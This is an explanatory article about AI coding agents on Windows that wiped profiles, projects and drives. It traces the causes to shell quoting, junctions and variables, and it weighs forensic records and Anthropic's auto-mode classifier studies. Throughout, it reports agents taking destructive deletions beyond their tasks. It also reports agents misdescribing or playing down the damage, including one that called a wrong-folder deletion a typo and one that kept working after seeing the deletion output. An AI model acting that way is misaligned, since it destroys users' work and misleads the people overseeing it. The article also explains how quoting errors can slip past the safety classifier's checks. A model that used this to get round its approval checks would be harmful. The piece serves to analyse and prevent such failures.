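Git Bash, a version of the Unix shell that many programmers install on Windows, writes `C:\Users` as `/c/Users`, and both names lead to the same folder. In August 2026 a Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 to back up their system, and the model concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, it mistook the user's own profile folder, `/c/Users/harih/`, for the misplaced copy, ran `rm -rf` on it, and then apologized for what it called a typo.

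In Git Bash, `/c/` means the C: drive, but in many Windows programs the first slash means the root of the current drive. If one of those programs copies files to `/c/Users/harih/backup`, they can end up in a new folder, `C:\c\Users\harih\backup`. An agent that finds the stray `C:\c` folder has good reason to remove it. In Git Bash, the stray copy of the profile is at `/c/c/Users/harih`, and leaving out one `/c` gives the path to the real profile. This is a guess about the August case, but it would account for both the misplaced backup and the "typo".

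### A junction that leads out of the test copy

A junction is a Windows folder entry that points to another folder. Most programs treat it as an ordinary folder, so a program that opens it ends up working in the other folder. Some tools for installing code libraries create hundreds of junctions to avoid storing the same files twice.

In September 2026 Claude Code was repairing a developer's software for analysing historical stock-options data, and had to refresh a test copy of the project as part of the work. The existing script couldn't update the copy in place, so the agent wrote a new one that deleted the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links to other folders. The new script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted files in the live project. The fullest account is by Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления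 48 тысяч файлов* ("'I broke something.' Claude confessed after deleting 48 thousand files").

The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332 were in the old copy, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were live files. If the 103 seconds reported in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* cover the whole log, the script deleted about 540 files a second. At that rate, half a million files would take about 15 minutes. The script had already finished when the agent told the developer to stop and read its message.

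The losses included part of the `.git` folder, where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history. The developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. All three accounts are based on the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online, and nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

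The `rmdir /s` command in cmd.exe would have avoided this, because it removes a junction without deleting the contents of the folder it points to. A script that lists files and deletes them one by one has to check for junctions itself. If it doesn't, the damage depends on where they lead. A junction to `C:\` would expose the whole drive, but most point to another project or a shared library, so a junction is more likely to explain a lost project than a lost drive.

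### A variable that holds the wrong folder

Scripts often keep a path in a variable, which is a named value that can change. The delete command then contains only the variable's name, so what it deletes depends on the variable's value when the command runs.

The developer Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 GB this way in August 2026. He was tired of agents leaving junk in `/tmp`, the Unix folder for temporary files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, he asked Claude Fable 5 for a script that would give each agent its own folder there and clear it afterwards without deleting files still in use. He found the first version too complicated and asked for a simpler one. Because the script deleted files permanently, the model started a second copy of itself to review the code. Anthropic's software flagged the task as risky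 and switched to an older model, Opus 5, and then to the still older Opus 4.8.

The error itself appears in 凤凰网's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026) ("Claude's safety mechanism fails badly: AI deletes developer's 700 GB home directory"). Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse to delete `/tmp` and Guillemot's home directory, the folder that holds all of a user's files. The script passed. The model then had to remove the temporary files from the test, and it used the same variable name again. In simplified form:

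```
target="$HOME"       # test: the script must refuse this folder
rm -rf "$target"     # cleanup: meant for the test's temporary files
```

The variable still held the path to the home directory, and the `/tmp` folder was untouched. Guillemot stopped the process when he noticed, but a week's work was already gone.

Both outlets suggest that the switch to a weaker model contributed. It may have, since weaker models lose track of variables more often. But nobody appears to have run the same review on Fable 5 for comparison, and Opus 5, one of the newer models in that chain, made the path error described above in the same month.

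An empty variable can make a command meant for one folder delete the contents of a drive. `Remove-Item -Recurse -Force "$build\*"` deletes the contents of the folder named in `$build`. If the script never set that variable, or misspelled it, PowerShell replaces it with an empty string and the path becomes `\*`, which matches everything in the root of the current drive.

Mixing shells makes this easy to do by accident. Agent software on Windows sometimes runs its commands in Git Bash, and a model may use that to call PowerShell:

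```
powershell -Command "$build = 'C:\work\build'; Remove-Item -Recurse -Force $build\*"
```

Inside double quotation marks, Bash replaces anything that looks like one of its own variables before PowerShell starts. If Bash has no variable called `build`, it inserts nothing, and PowerShell receives this:

```
 = 'C:\work\build'; Remove-Item -Recurse -Force \*
```

PowerShell reports an error for the first half because there is no command called `=`. By default, it then runs the second half, which deletes the contents of the drive. Single quotation marks around the whole PowerShell command would have stopped Bash from changing it, but the path inside would then need a different kind of quotation mark.

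OpenAI traced a handful of deletions in July 2026 to the variable `HOME`, which holds the path of the user's home directory. In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison 2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux wrote that GPT-5.6 would try to redefine `HOME` as a temporary directory, then delete the real home directory by mistake. He said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access with no sandbox or automatic review.

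Sottiaux didn't explain how the mix-up happened, but it could have happened in several ways. In Bash, `HOME=/tmp/test rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes the real home directory instead of `/tmp/test`, because Bash fills in the old value of `HOME` before applying the new one. Agent software often starts a new shell for each command, so a value set in one is gone by the next. In PowerShell, the `$HOME` variable is read-only, so an attempt to change it produces an error, after which a script normally continues with the original value.

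### What survives a recursive delete

Even a command that reaches the root of C: leaves behind files in use, because a program can lock the files it has open. In *Agent wiped D*, the folders of Steam, Baidu Netdisk and the antivirus program Huorong survived because those programs were in use. The agent did delete `rg.exe`, a search tool that belongs to Cursor and runs only briefly.

A delete command also leaves the shell's current folder in place, for a similar reason. According to Microsoft's `rmdir` page, trying to delete that folder produces an error about a file "being used by another process". The files inside can still be deleted unless something else has them open, so the folder can be left empty. This may be what happened to the Cursor user whose Desktop disappeared except for the outline of one folder.

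Windows also protects its own files through permissions. A program needs administrator rights to delete anything in `C:\Windows` or `C:\Program Files`, and without them it gets the error "Access is denied", as Tutorial Reference notes. Most programs start without those rights even when the user is an administrator. An agent gets them if the user opens its terminal with "Run as administrator", and it can then do more damage. Even with those rights, it couldn't delete many Windows files without first changing their permissions, because they belong to a system account called TrustedInstaller.

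After each refusal, `rmdir` moves on to the next file. Few files are protected in the user's own folder, which holds documents and, in its AppData folder, some programs. The user in *Cursor wiped out my hard disk* couldn't look up part of the version information for the bug report because the agent had deleted Cursor. The computer often keeps much of Windows, which the owner could have reinstalled, but loses most of what the owner made. A second drive such as D: usually holds few protected files, so the same command tends to delete a larger share of it.

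### Which explanations fit Cook's case

The explanation involving nested quotation marks best fits the reported details. They produce a malformed PowerShell command that still runs, uses `rmdir`, and targets the root of a drive. That drive would be C: if the shell was working anywhere on C:, as it is on most PCs. But Cook's remark about `rmdir` and the suspected PowerShell error are both weak evidence.

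The explanation that Bash emptied a variable before PowerShell started fits nearly as well. This would also garble a PowerShell command and let part of it run on the root. Such a command would more naturally contain `Remove-Item` than `rmdir`, but PowerShell accepts both names, so Cook's remark is only weak evidence for one explanation over the other. This explanation also requires Claude Code to have been running commands through Git Bash, and neither Bliźniuk nor Life.ru names the shell it used.

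A mistake over `HOME`, a reused variable or a confusion between `/c/` and `C:\` would more likely have emptied Cook's user folder than the drive. These causes are still possible, because people describe such losses loosely. The Reddit user whose profile folder Opus 5 deleted wrote that it had wiped "my entire drive". The `/c/` confusion fits less well with a PowerShell error, because it arises in a Unix-style shell. A junction is the least likely known cause, because it would have had to lead to the root or to Cook's user folder, and it involves no syntax error.

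The talk of a syntax error could also be mistaken. The command may have been written correctly and as the model intended, but Opus 5.5 could have misjudged what a folder contained, as Claude Cowork did with Davidov's family photos.

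## Finding out which command did it

The possible explanations for Cook's loss involve different commands, so an exact record of the command would rule most of them out. An investigator would still need separate evidence to find out which program issued it, why its target was wrong and what allowed it to run. For example, a log might show that cmd.exe ran `rmdir /s /q \` at 14:05, but not whether an agent or an installer had started cmd.exe.

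The two press accounts of Cook's case describe the program and the disabled checks, but do not give the command or a confirmed reason for its target.

### Where the records are

A Windows PC may hold several records of a deletion, nearly all of them on the C: drive. Roughly in order of worth, they are:

| Record | Where it is | On by default? | Chance of surviving a deleted C: drive |
|---|---|---|---|
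| Claude Code's session transcripts | `%USERPROFILE%\.claude\projects` | Yes, for 30 days | Poor, because few files in the user's folder have protection |
| Cursor's conversation database | `%APPDATA%\Cursor\User\globalStorage\state.vscdb` | Yes | Fair, if Cursor was open |
| PowerShell history | `%APPDATA%\Microsoft\Windows\PowerShell\PSReadLine` | Yes | Poor |
| PowerShell script-block log | `C:\Windows\System32\Winevt\Logs` | No | Good |
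| Windows process-creation events | The same folder, in the Security log | No | Good |
| NTFS change journal | A hidden file on the drive itself | Yes | Good, but the oldest entries soon go |

Formatting the drive destroys them all, so the user should copy them to another disk before reinstalling Windows.

The transcript is the most useful record because it can contain both the command and the reason for it. According to Anthropic, it stores everything that passes through one of Claude Code's tools as plain text, including the output of commands. *Claude Code Transcript Format*, an unofficial description, lists a timestamp and the working directory among the fields on every line. The working directory shows which drive a lone backslash referred to. A transcript can't show how two shells parsed a command, but anyone who has the exact text can test it with `echo`.

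Cook's transcript may no longer exist. The deletion could easily have erased it, and a nightly backup would contain only the part written before the backup ran. Claude Code also deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, though it normally keeps those from Claude desktop app sessions. If the 30-day limit applied, a transcript that survived the accident would have been deleted by early November unless he stopped using the program, changed the setting, or copied the file elsewhere.

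The company behind the agent may have its own record of the conversation. Cursor's staff often ask for a conversation's Request ID, which presumably lets them find the conversation on their servers. If Anthropic did diagnose Cook's error, as Bliźniuk reports, it probably worked from such a record or from a log that Cook sent.

A user who wants to publish a transcript should search it for passwords first. Claude Code doesn't encrypt the file, and it records any credential that a command prints.

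### What PowerShell and Windows can add

The PowerShell history file records what someone has entered at the command line, according to Microsoft's *about_PSReadLine*. Agent software normally starts PowerShell in the background and passes it a command, so the agent's `rmdir` would be missing from the file. The history could still show how the user had started Claude Code, including the skip-permissions flag, or that the user had typed the deletion by hand. A missing line proves little, because PowerShell leaves out many lines that contain words such as "password" or "token".

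Once a user turns on script-block logging, PowerShell writes the text of the commands it processes, including an agent's, to the Windows event log as event 4104. Microsoft's *about_Logging_Windows* confirms that this applies to automated commands as well as typed ones. PowerShell 7 has its own log, separate from the one Microsoft's *about_Logging* describes for version 5.1, and an administrator has to register it with Windows before it records anything.

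Windows can also record each program start as event 4688. Turner's *Command line process auditing* explains that one setting turns on the event and another adds the full command line. Both are off by default.

With both kinds of logging on, an investigator could compare the command before and after PowerShell passed it to cmd.exe. Event 4104 would contain the command as the model wrote it, with the folder's full path. Event 4688 would contain the command as cmd.exe received it, with a backslash standing alone if the quoting had failed. Event 4688 also records which program started each new program, so the investigator could trace cmd.exe back to PowerShell and then to the agent software. `Remove-Item` runs inside PowerShell without starting a new program, so event 4104 is the better record of it.

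These logs have a good chance of surviving. *EventID 4104*, a forensic reference page, places the PowerShell log inside the protected Windows folder, and Windows keeps its log files open while it runs. But few home users have turned the logging on, and turning it on after a loss won't show what caused the loss.

That leaves the NTFS change journal, which is separate from the journal that protects the file system in a power cut. Each record identifies a file, the time and the type of change, according to Microsoft's *Keeping an Eye on Your NTFS Drives*. The journal doesn't identify the program responsible, and it holds too little information to reverse a change, according to Microsoft's *Change Journal Records*. The journal's own file is hidden from the command shell, so a recursive delete should not remove it.

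The journal is useful mainly because it records the order of the deletions. `rmdir` usually works through folders alphabetically, so a command run on the root of C: would reach `Program Files` before `Users`. If the journal showed deletions only in the user's own folder, a mistake involving `HOME` would be much more likely than a quoting error.

The journal may be too small to hold every deletion, however. *Reading USN Journal with .NET* gives a default size of about 32 MB on the system drive, and Microsoft's *File Systems*, written for an older version of Windows, gives a record size of 80 to 100 bytes. That leaves room for roughly 335,000 to 420,000 records. If an agent deleted half a million files, records of the later deletions would push out the records of the first ones, which are the most useful for identifying the target. Ordinary use of the PC then pushes out more.

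### The Cursor case of June 2026

One Cursor user recovered enough of these records to answer most of the questions. *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a post on Cursor's forum, describes how the user asked the agent to move a project folder from the Desktop to the D: drive. Cursor's Auto-Run setting was on, so it could run shell commands without asking. The move succeeded, and the agent then decided to delete the empty folder left on the Desktop.

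The user noticed the damage at about 23:00 on 15 June and reinstalled Windows around midnight, because they needed the computer for work the next day. They already suspected Cursor, so they first copied its data folders, which had survived. Cursor probably had its database open during the deletion, which would have protected it. On a later day off, the user had an AI model, GLM-5.2, search the copy. The database still contained the conversation and this command, shortened here at the end:

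```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"c:\Users\zhengxx\Desktop\安防分析\"" 2>&1; python -c "..."
```

The part after the semicolon only checked whether the folder still existed. The agent had described the command as forcing the removal of an empty Desktop folder. The database therefore showed both the command Cursor had run and what it was intended to delete.

It also held the output, about 95 KB of lines such as this, which ends with the Chinese for "access denied":

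```
\PROGRA~1\CMAKE_~1\share\cmake-3.31\Modules\Compiler\XL-C.cmake - 拒绝访问。
```

`PROGRA~1` is a short name that Windows keeps for `Program Files`. A command that removed only one empty folder on the Desktop would not have touched anything there. The user estimated the loss at 200 GB. They wrote that free space had dropped from 400 GB to 200 GB, but they must have meant used space, because deleting files frees space.

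When `rmdir` can't delete a file, it normally prints a path that begins with the target it was given. The lines here start with a lone backslash, which is the target `rmdir` receives when PowerShell treats `\"` as the end of the string. The user's explanation of the wrong target is nearly right. They believed that cmd.exe had mishandled the inner quotation marks and that `rmdir` had received `C:\`, but then the lines would have started with `C:\PROGRA~1`.

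The semicolon is further evidence that PowerShell parsed the line first, since cmd.exe doesn't separate commands with semicolons. Git Bash does, but it would have handled `\"` correctly. If cmd.exe had been the only shell, the path would have kept a stray backslash in front of `c:`, and `rmdir` would probably have rejected it.

In another thread, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, Cursor's staff located the fault between PowerShell and cmd.exe. The agent in that case was trying to delete one add-on folder for ComfyUI, an image-generation program, but instead deleted games and other files from the root of D:. A reply in the thread links to the June report as the same problem.

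A different bug could also have been involved. In *The cursor completely formatted my C drive*, staff told a user with Russian Windows settings that a text-encoding bug in PowerShell scripts, since fixed, could turn a command for one folder into a command for the drive root. The June folder had a Chinese name, so the output alone doesn't rule out that bug. But the quoting error produces the lone backslash whatever the folder's name, so it is the simpler explanation. Running the `echo` test in the same version of Cursor, once with a Chinese folder name and once with an English one, would help tell the two bugs apart.

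There is less evidence about what allowed the command to run. One step earlier, Cursor had recorded the user's decision on a file deletion as "accepted". The three shell commands around the accident, including the one that deleted the drive, had no decision field. The user concluded that Cursor had never asked for approval, which fits with Auto-Run. However, Cursor may not store decisions about shell commands, and the user didn't compare these entries with one for a shell command they had approved by hand.

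The command ran at 21:56. Cursor recorded in its main log at 22:09:30 and 22:18:06 that a folder it was watching had disappeared. The user described these times as matching, although the log entries came 13 and 22 minutes after the command. The delay supports the main conclusion, because a command working alphabetically through the whole drive could well need that long to reach a project folder under `Users`, whereas removing an empty folder takes an instant.

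A Cursor staff member replied that the case matched behaviour they already knew about on Windows and that the agent should have deleted only the one folder. They couldn't say when a fix would come. They also confirmed the user's finding that Cursor's list of files deleted by AI omits anything an agent deletes through the shell. The user had offered a 2.5 MB extract of the database for checking, but the staff member didn't say that anyone had examined it, so the reply doesn't independently confirm the details of the case.

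### Why an agent's apology is weak evidence

In its next piece of reasoning, the agent in the June case wrote in Chinese that a quotation problem had made `rmdir` delete the root of C: by mistake, and that the move had succeeded. The stored command and output support this diagnosis. Without them it would be much weaker evidence, because a model can't directly observe how a shell reads a line. It writes a plausible explanation from the text of its command and whatever output came back, and that explanation can sound just as certain when it is wrong.

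In *CRITICAL BUG*, Google's agent Antigravity wrote that it had reviewed an internal log and found a syntax error in its command, `rmdir /s /q \`. That command would have caused the loss, and it resembles the Cursor cases. But the user posted no log, and their summary blamed a misread path. The model may have written that command, or a longer one that lost its quotation marks on the way to cmd.exe. It may also have inferred the command from the damage rather than found it in a log. The agent's long declaration of shame and guilt doesn't help establish which of these happened.

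An agent can also misdescribe its mistake when it apologizes. Claude Opus 5 called the August deletion a typo, but according to Tom's Hardware, the model had mistaken one folder for another. The difference matters to anyone trying to prevent a repeat, because checking the spelling of a path would catch a typo but not a correctly spelled path to the wrong folder.

Some agents play the damage down. *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command* describes a case from 13 May 2026 on a Windows web server. The user had typed only "sync". Cursor's agent, running with administrator rights, used PowerShell to send cmd.exe a nested command with `rd`, another name for `rmdir`, and about 250 GB disappeared. The output listed deletions under `\inetpub\`, the usual folder for websites, and here too the path began with a single backslash. According to the user, the agent read this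 output, treated it as unimportant and kept working. The user reported having the exact command and recordings of the terminal but published only the command's general form, and Cursor's staff had to ask for the rest, so outsiders can check less of this case than of the June one.

Cursor's staff have sometimes had to rely on an agent's account themselves. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, they worked from a screenshot of the agent's reasoning, where it supposed that a build folder "may not have been fully cleared". The screenshot is fairly good evidence of why an agent asked to copy a repository began deleting things, but poor evidence of what the final command targeted. The thread shows that command with dots in place of the path and omits its output.

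### What one report can show about frequency

Even a well-documented case shows only that an accident can happen. Estimating how often it happens requires a count of accidents and a count of sessions, and the public reports about Cursor, Codex, Antigravity and Claude Code provide neither. Twenty accidents would mean a risk of 1 in 1,000 if there were 20,000 sessions, but 1 in a million if there were 20 million. Bliźniuk writes that such mishaps are increasing like an avalanche every month, but he gives no figures. Reports could also increase because more people use agents, even if each session has become safer.

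Dramatic losses are also much more likely to get attention. The Reddit post about the 48,000 deleted files drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, according to InternetUA, in *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("'I broke something'"). The same developer had already completed ten repair tasks with Claude Code without trouble, which would not have made the news. Reports also undercount small accidents, because people who quickly restore a lost folder seldom post about it and some losses go unnoticed.

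The reports are more useful as evidence of a shared cause. When several unrelated losses involve the same nested command, coincidence is unlikely, and developers have a specific fault to fix.

Cook's earlier run of trouble-free sessions has the opposite weakness. Life.ru doesn't say how many there were, so the two examples below use an invented figure of 500. They assume that each session has the same risk, independent of the others.

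Suppose a user has had 500 sessions without an accident. If the risk per session is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)^500. With a risk of 0.6%, that is 0.994^500, or about 5%, and a higher risk makes it smaller. By the usual 95% standard, the user's experience is compatible with any risk from zero to about 0.6%, or one accident in roughly 170 sessions. At that upper limit, the chance of at least one accident in the next 500 sessions would be about 95%.

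As a second example, suppose the risk is 1 in 1,000 per session. The chance of getting through 500 sessions without an accident is 0.999^500, or about 61%. Most users would have no trouble and might reasonably conclude that the agent was safe. But out of 1,000 users who each ran 500 sessions, about 390 would have at least one accident, and any of them could write a post like Cook's.

An agent that deletes folders through two shells on Windows is more likely to wipe a drive than one that corrects spelling in a document, so 500 safe sessions of correcting spelling are little evidence that deleting folders is safe. The companies that run agents are better placed to count sessions and sort them by type, and Anthropic has published some rates of harm per session.

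## Deciding who approves an agent's commands

Agent software can ask the user to approve each command, run it unchecked, or have a second model judge it. Claude Code offers all three options, and according to both news reports, Cook let it run commands unchecked. Anthropic advised him to let the second model decide. Most of the evidence for that advice comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and benefits when customers leave it running longer.

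### The user approves each command

In Manual mode, the agent doesn't need permission to read the project's files or run commands that change nothing, such as listing a folder. When a permission prompt appears, the user can approve the command, refuse it, or approve it and turn off prompts for similar commands. The last choice saves an allow rule for matching commands.

Approval prompts interrupt developers' work. Anthropic estimates that they require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. The agent also waits for each answer, so a job that starts at 10 p.m. can stop at 10:05 and stay stopped until the user answers the next morning.

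People cope with approval prompts by accepting nearly all of them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so these rates alone don't show carelessness. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting a task, so they read some of what the agent shows them. A plan is also easier to disagree with than a command, because people can dislike it for reasons unrelated to safety.

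Many users also gradually remove the prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything that starts an interpreter such as Python or Node. An interpreter rule is nearly as broad as allowing everything, because a Python script can delete a folder as easily as `rmdir` can. Someone with such a rule still sees prompts and may feel in control, but a destructive command might run without one.

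### Nobody approves them

The skip-permissions flag removes the interruptions altogether. The first time someone uses it in an interactive session, Claude Code shows a warning and asks the user to accept responsibility for what follows. It saves the answer, so later sessions start without the warning. Anthropic tells users to use this mode only in isolated environments, such as virtual machines, where the agent can't damage the host computer.

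According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start this way. The figure covers sessions, so a few heavy users could account for many of them, and it doesn't separate people working in an isolated environment from those on their own PC. Cook's reported reasons, irritation with the safeguards and a wish to leave the agent running for hours, are probably common.

By October Cook could have used auto mode instead. It had been the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August, and Anthropic (2026) reports in its changelog that it extended this default to every plan on 28 September. The flag overrides the default, so Cook must have typed it or started Claude Code in a way that included it, perhaps through a shortcut he had made before the change.

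Claude Code keeps a few fixed checks even with the flag. When its PowerShell tool is on, it blocks `Remove-Item` on a drive root, a top-level folder such as `C:\Windows`, or the user's home folder. Since version 2.1.283, it has also blocked `rmdir` on those folders when the agent runs it through cmd.exe. It normally prompts the user before running `rm` in a Unix-style shell, and since late September the terminal version has blocked the command if nobody responds within two minutes.

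Claude Code therefore already had part of the permanent block that Cook reportedly wished for. *Claude Code 2.1.288 Fixes Dangerous rm Bypass, but npm Stable Lags* (Windows Forum, 2026) reported that even the slower "stable" release was at version 2.1.285 on 3 October, three days before Cook's thread. A current copy should have refused a plain `rmdir /s /q C:\` sent from PowerShell through cmd.exe, with or without the flag.

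Cook may have been running an older version, or the agent may have used a different shell. The command may also not have looked like a deletion of the root. Claude Code works out the target from the command's text, and a quoting error can make that text name a harmless folder when the command cmd.exe receives targets the whole drive. Anthropic doesn't say how the cmd.exe check handles such errors, but admits that its similar check on `rm` can miss commands.

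### A classifier approves them

In auto mode, Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order. It first looks for a matching rule set by the user, but ignores the broadest allow rules, including those for Python and Node, because they would let dangerous commands skip the review. It then allows edits to files in the project folder and most read-only actions. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands that change something. The exceptions include recognised deletions of critical folders, which normally get the fixed treatment described above.

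The classifier that Anthropic described in March worked in two stages. The first was quick, gave only a yes or no, and was biased towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the model reviewed the same material again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own staff, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage cut that to 0.4%.

At a 0.4% error rate, an agent that takes 500 actions in a session would be wrongly blocked about twice. Most of these blocks don't interrupt the user, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Each review also adds a short delay, and on some accounts it counts towards paid usage.

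The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands. The version in Claude Code doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands, so the agent can't talk it into approving a command, and hostile text in a web page can't reach it directly. But it also can't see folder listings. When Davidov's agent ran `rm -rf` on a folder of family photos that it took to be empty, a classifier with these inputs could not have checked whether it was. Claude Code partly makes up for this by running `git status` before some destructive commands and telling the classifier whether there is unsaved work, but that helps only with files in a Git repository.

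Anthropic lists irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session among the actions the classifier should block by default. The user can lift such a block by naming the action and its target, but a vague instruction to clean up is not enough. The user can also add restrictions in conversation, such as "don't delete anything outside this folder". The classifier treats these as reasons to block, but they can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

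OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called auto review, and the GPT-5.6 deletions of July were most common in sessions with neither auto review nor a sandbox. That is consistent with the argument for having a second model approve commands, but OpenAI didn't say how many people use each setting.

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic published its main comparison in August 2026, when it announced the new default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 people to work in an environment built for the study. They knew it was a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the participant approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approval did no harm.

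The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
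| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught about 5% of them. Requiring both auto mode and a tester to approve every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, so adding a reviewer as inattentive as these testers makes almost no difference.

The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster from the start.

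The gap is too wide to be due to chance, since the margin of error for samples of this size is about two percentage points. It is less certain that the gap would be as wide on a developer's own computer. The testers were paid to finish a session and had none of their own files at stake, which probably made them less careful than someone who could lose their own data. On the other hand, the test commands were clearly dangerous, and real accidents often involve commands that look routine.

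The testers also had to notice one bad command while trying to get something else done, whereas the classifier only judges commands. This reflects real use, but it means the study measures attention more than knowledge. A developer who studied every prompt would do much better than 13.6%, but few people do that for hours.

Anthropic's study also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have stopped in the same sessions. Without that number, the share of dangerous commands it stopped is hard to interpret, because a classifier that blocked everything would have stopped 100% of them. The 0.4% figure from March suggests that auto mode didn't do so well by blocking indiscriminately, though that figure comes from an earlier version and from Anthropic's own staff.

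### What auto mode lets through

Willison accepted that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run. If a home user's agent produced one such command a month and auto mode had an independent 89% chance of stopping each, the chance that at least one would run within a year is 1 − 0.89^12, or about 75%.

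In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly have been between 9% and 30%. The fall from 17% to 11% is therefore weak evidence that auto mode improved between March and August, especially since the August commands were clearly dangerous and the March ones came from real work. An independent test on ambiguous tasks, published in April 2026, found more misses than Anthropic had.

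In most of the March misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. With a badly quoted command, however, the danger itself is hard to detect. Neither of Anthropic's tests gives a separate miss rate for such commands.

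Anthropic has since worked to reduce the misses, using artificial attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, planted in records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, its miss rate across the whole set fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. But Apollo designed the attacks to be malicious, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a rate for ordinary use.

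### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 in which people used Claude Code for their own work. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

To get these figures, Anthropic had a model give each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had requested the action. For severity, overwriting a scratch file, which is easy to undo, scored 0, deleting rows from a live company database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. "Serious" meant a severity of 7 or more. Anthropic says manual approval did worse at every level of severity it tested.

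The examples are about companies, so it is unclear how the model would have graded a wiped home PC. Losing the only copy of years of work might well have reached 7, but a loss like Cook's, who recovered 98% of the data from a backup, might have scored lower.

The percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. The share of all manual sessions that end in serious harm must be far lower than 6.3%, but Anthropic doesn't give it.

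The flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten of every 100,000 sessions in each mode cause serious harm, and that the safety systems flag all ten. If the systems flag 159 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 417 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions are harmful but only 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions are, even though the two modes are equally safe. The bias could also run the other way. Nobody outside Anthropic can rule out such a bias without knowing the number of sessions in each mode and the share that the systems flagged.

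Anthropic also does not describe any attempt to match the two groups. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so its users had chosen it and may have been more experienced or doing different work. The manual group probably also included people whose broad allow rules let commands run without a prompt. The comparison therefore fairly reflects how people use the two modes in practice, but it is a poor test of careful manual review.

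For Cook's case, the most useful comparison would be between auto mode and the skip-permissions flag. Anthropic published no harm rate for sessions with the flag. Their rate is very likely higher than auto mode's, because the flag removes the classifier without replacing it, but the size of the difference is unknown.

### Cherny's reply to Cook

According to Bliźniuk's paraphrase, Boris Cherny told Cook that the case showed why Anthropic had built auto mode and made it the default. This implies that auto mode would probably have stopped the deletion, but Bliźniuk doesn't quote Cherny as saying so.

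That is a reasonable bet for an unknown dangerous command. However, the 89% covers clearly dangerous commands, and the one that emptied Cook's drive may have looked harmless. For instance, the GPT-5.3 Codex script that erased a drive in February had a quoting error, but it would have looked like a simple clean-up to anyone reading it.

Suppose Cook's agent wrote a command with the same fault, which appeared to delete only `C:\Users\Ana\old project`. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what a command would really do, so it might work through the rules of both shells and find the stray backslash. In the March design, though, the quick first pass would have had to flag the command, and that pass answered without reasoning. The classifier is also a Claude model by default. If Claude models tend to write `\"` in PowerShell by mistake, they may also overlook it.

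If the classifier missed the fault, its decision would depend on what the user had asked for. If the agent had decided by itself to delete an old project, the rule about files that existed before the session would probably have blocked the command. Auto mode would then have saved the drive, even though it blocked the command only to protect one folder. But if the user had asked the agent to delete that folder, or the agent had created it an hour earlier, the classifier would have had good reason to approve. This was the situation of the Cursor user who lost about 80 GB from the D: drive after asking the agent to delete an app it had built in the same session.

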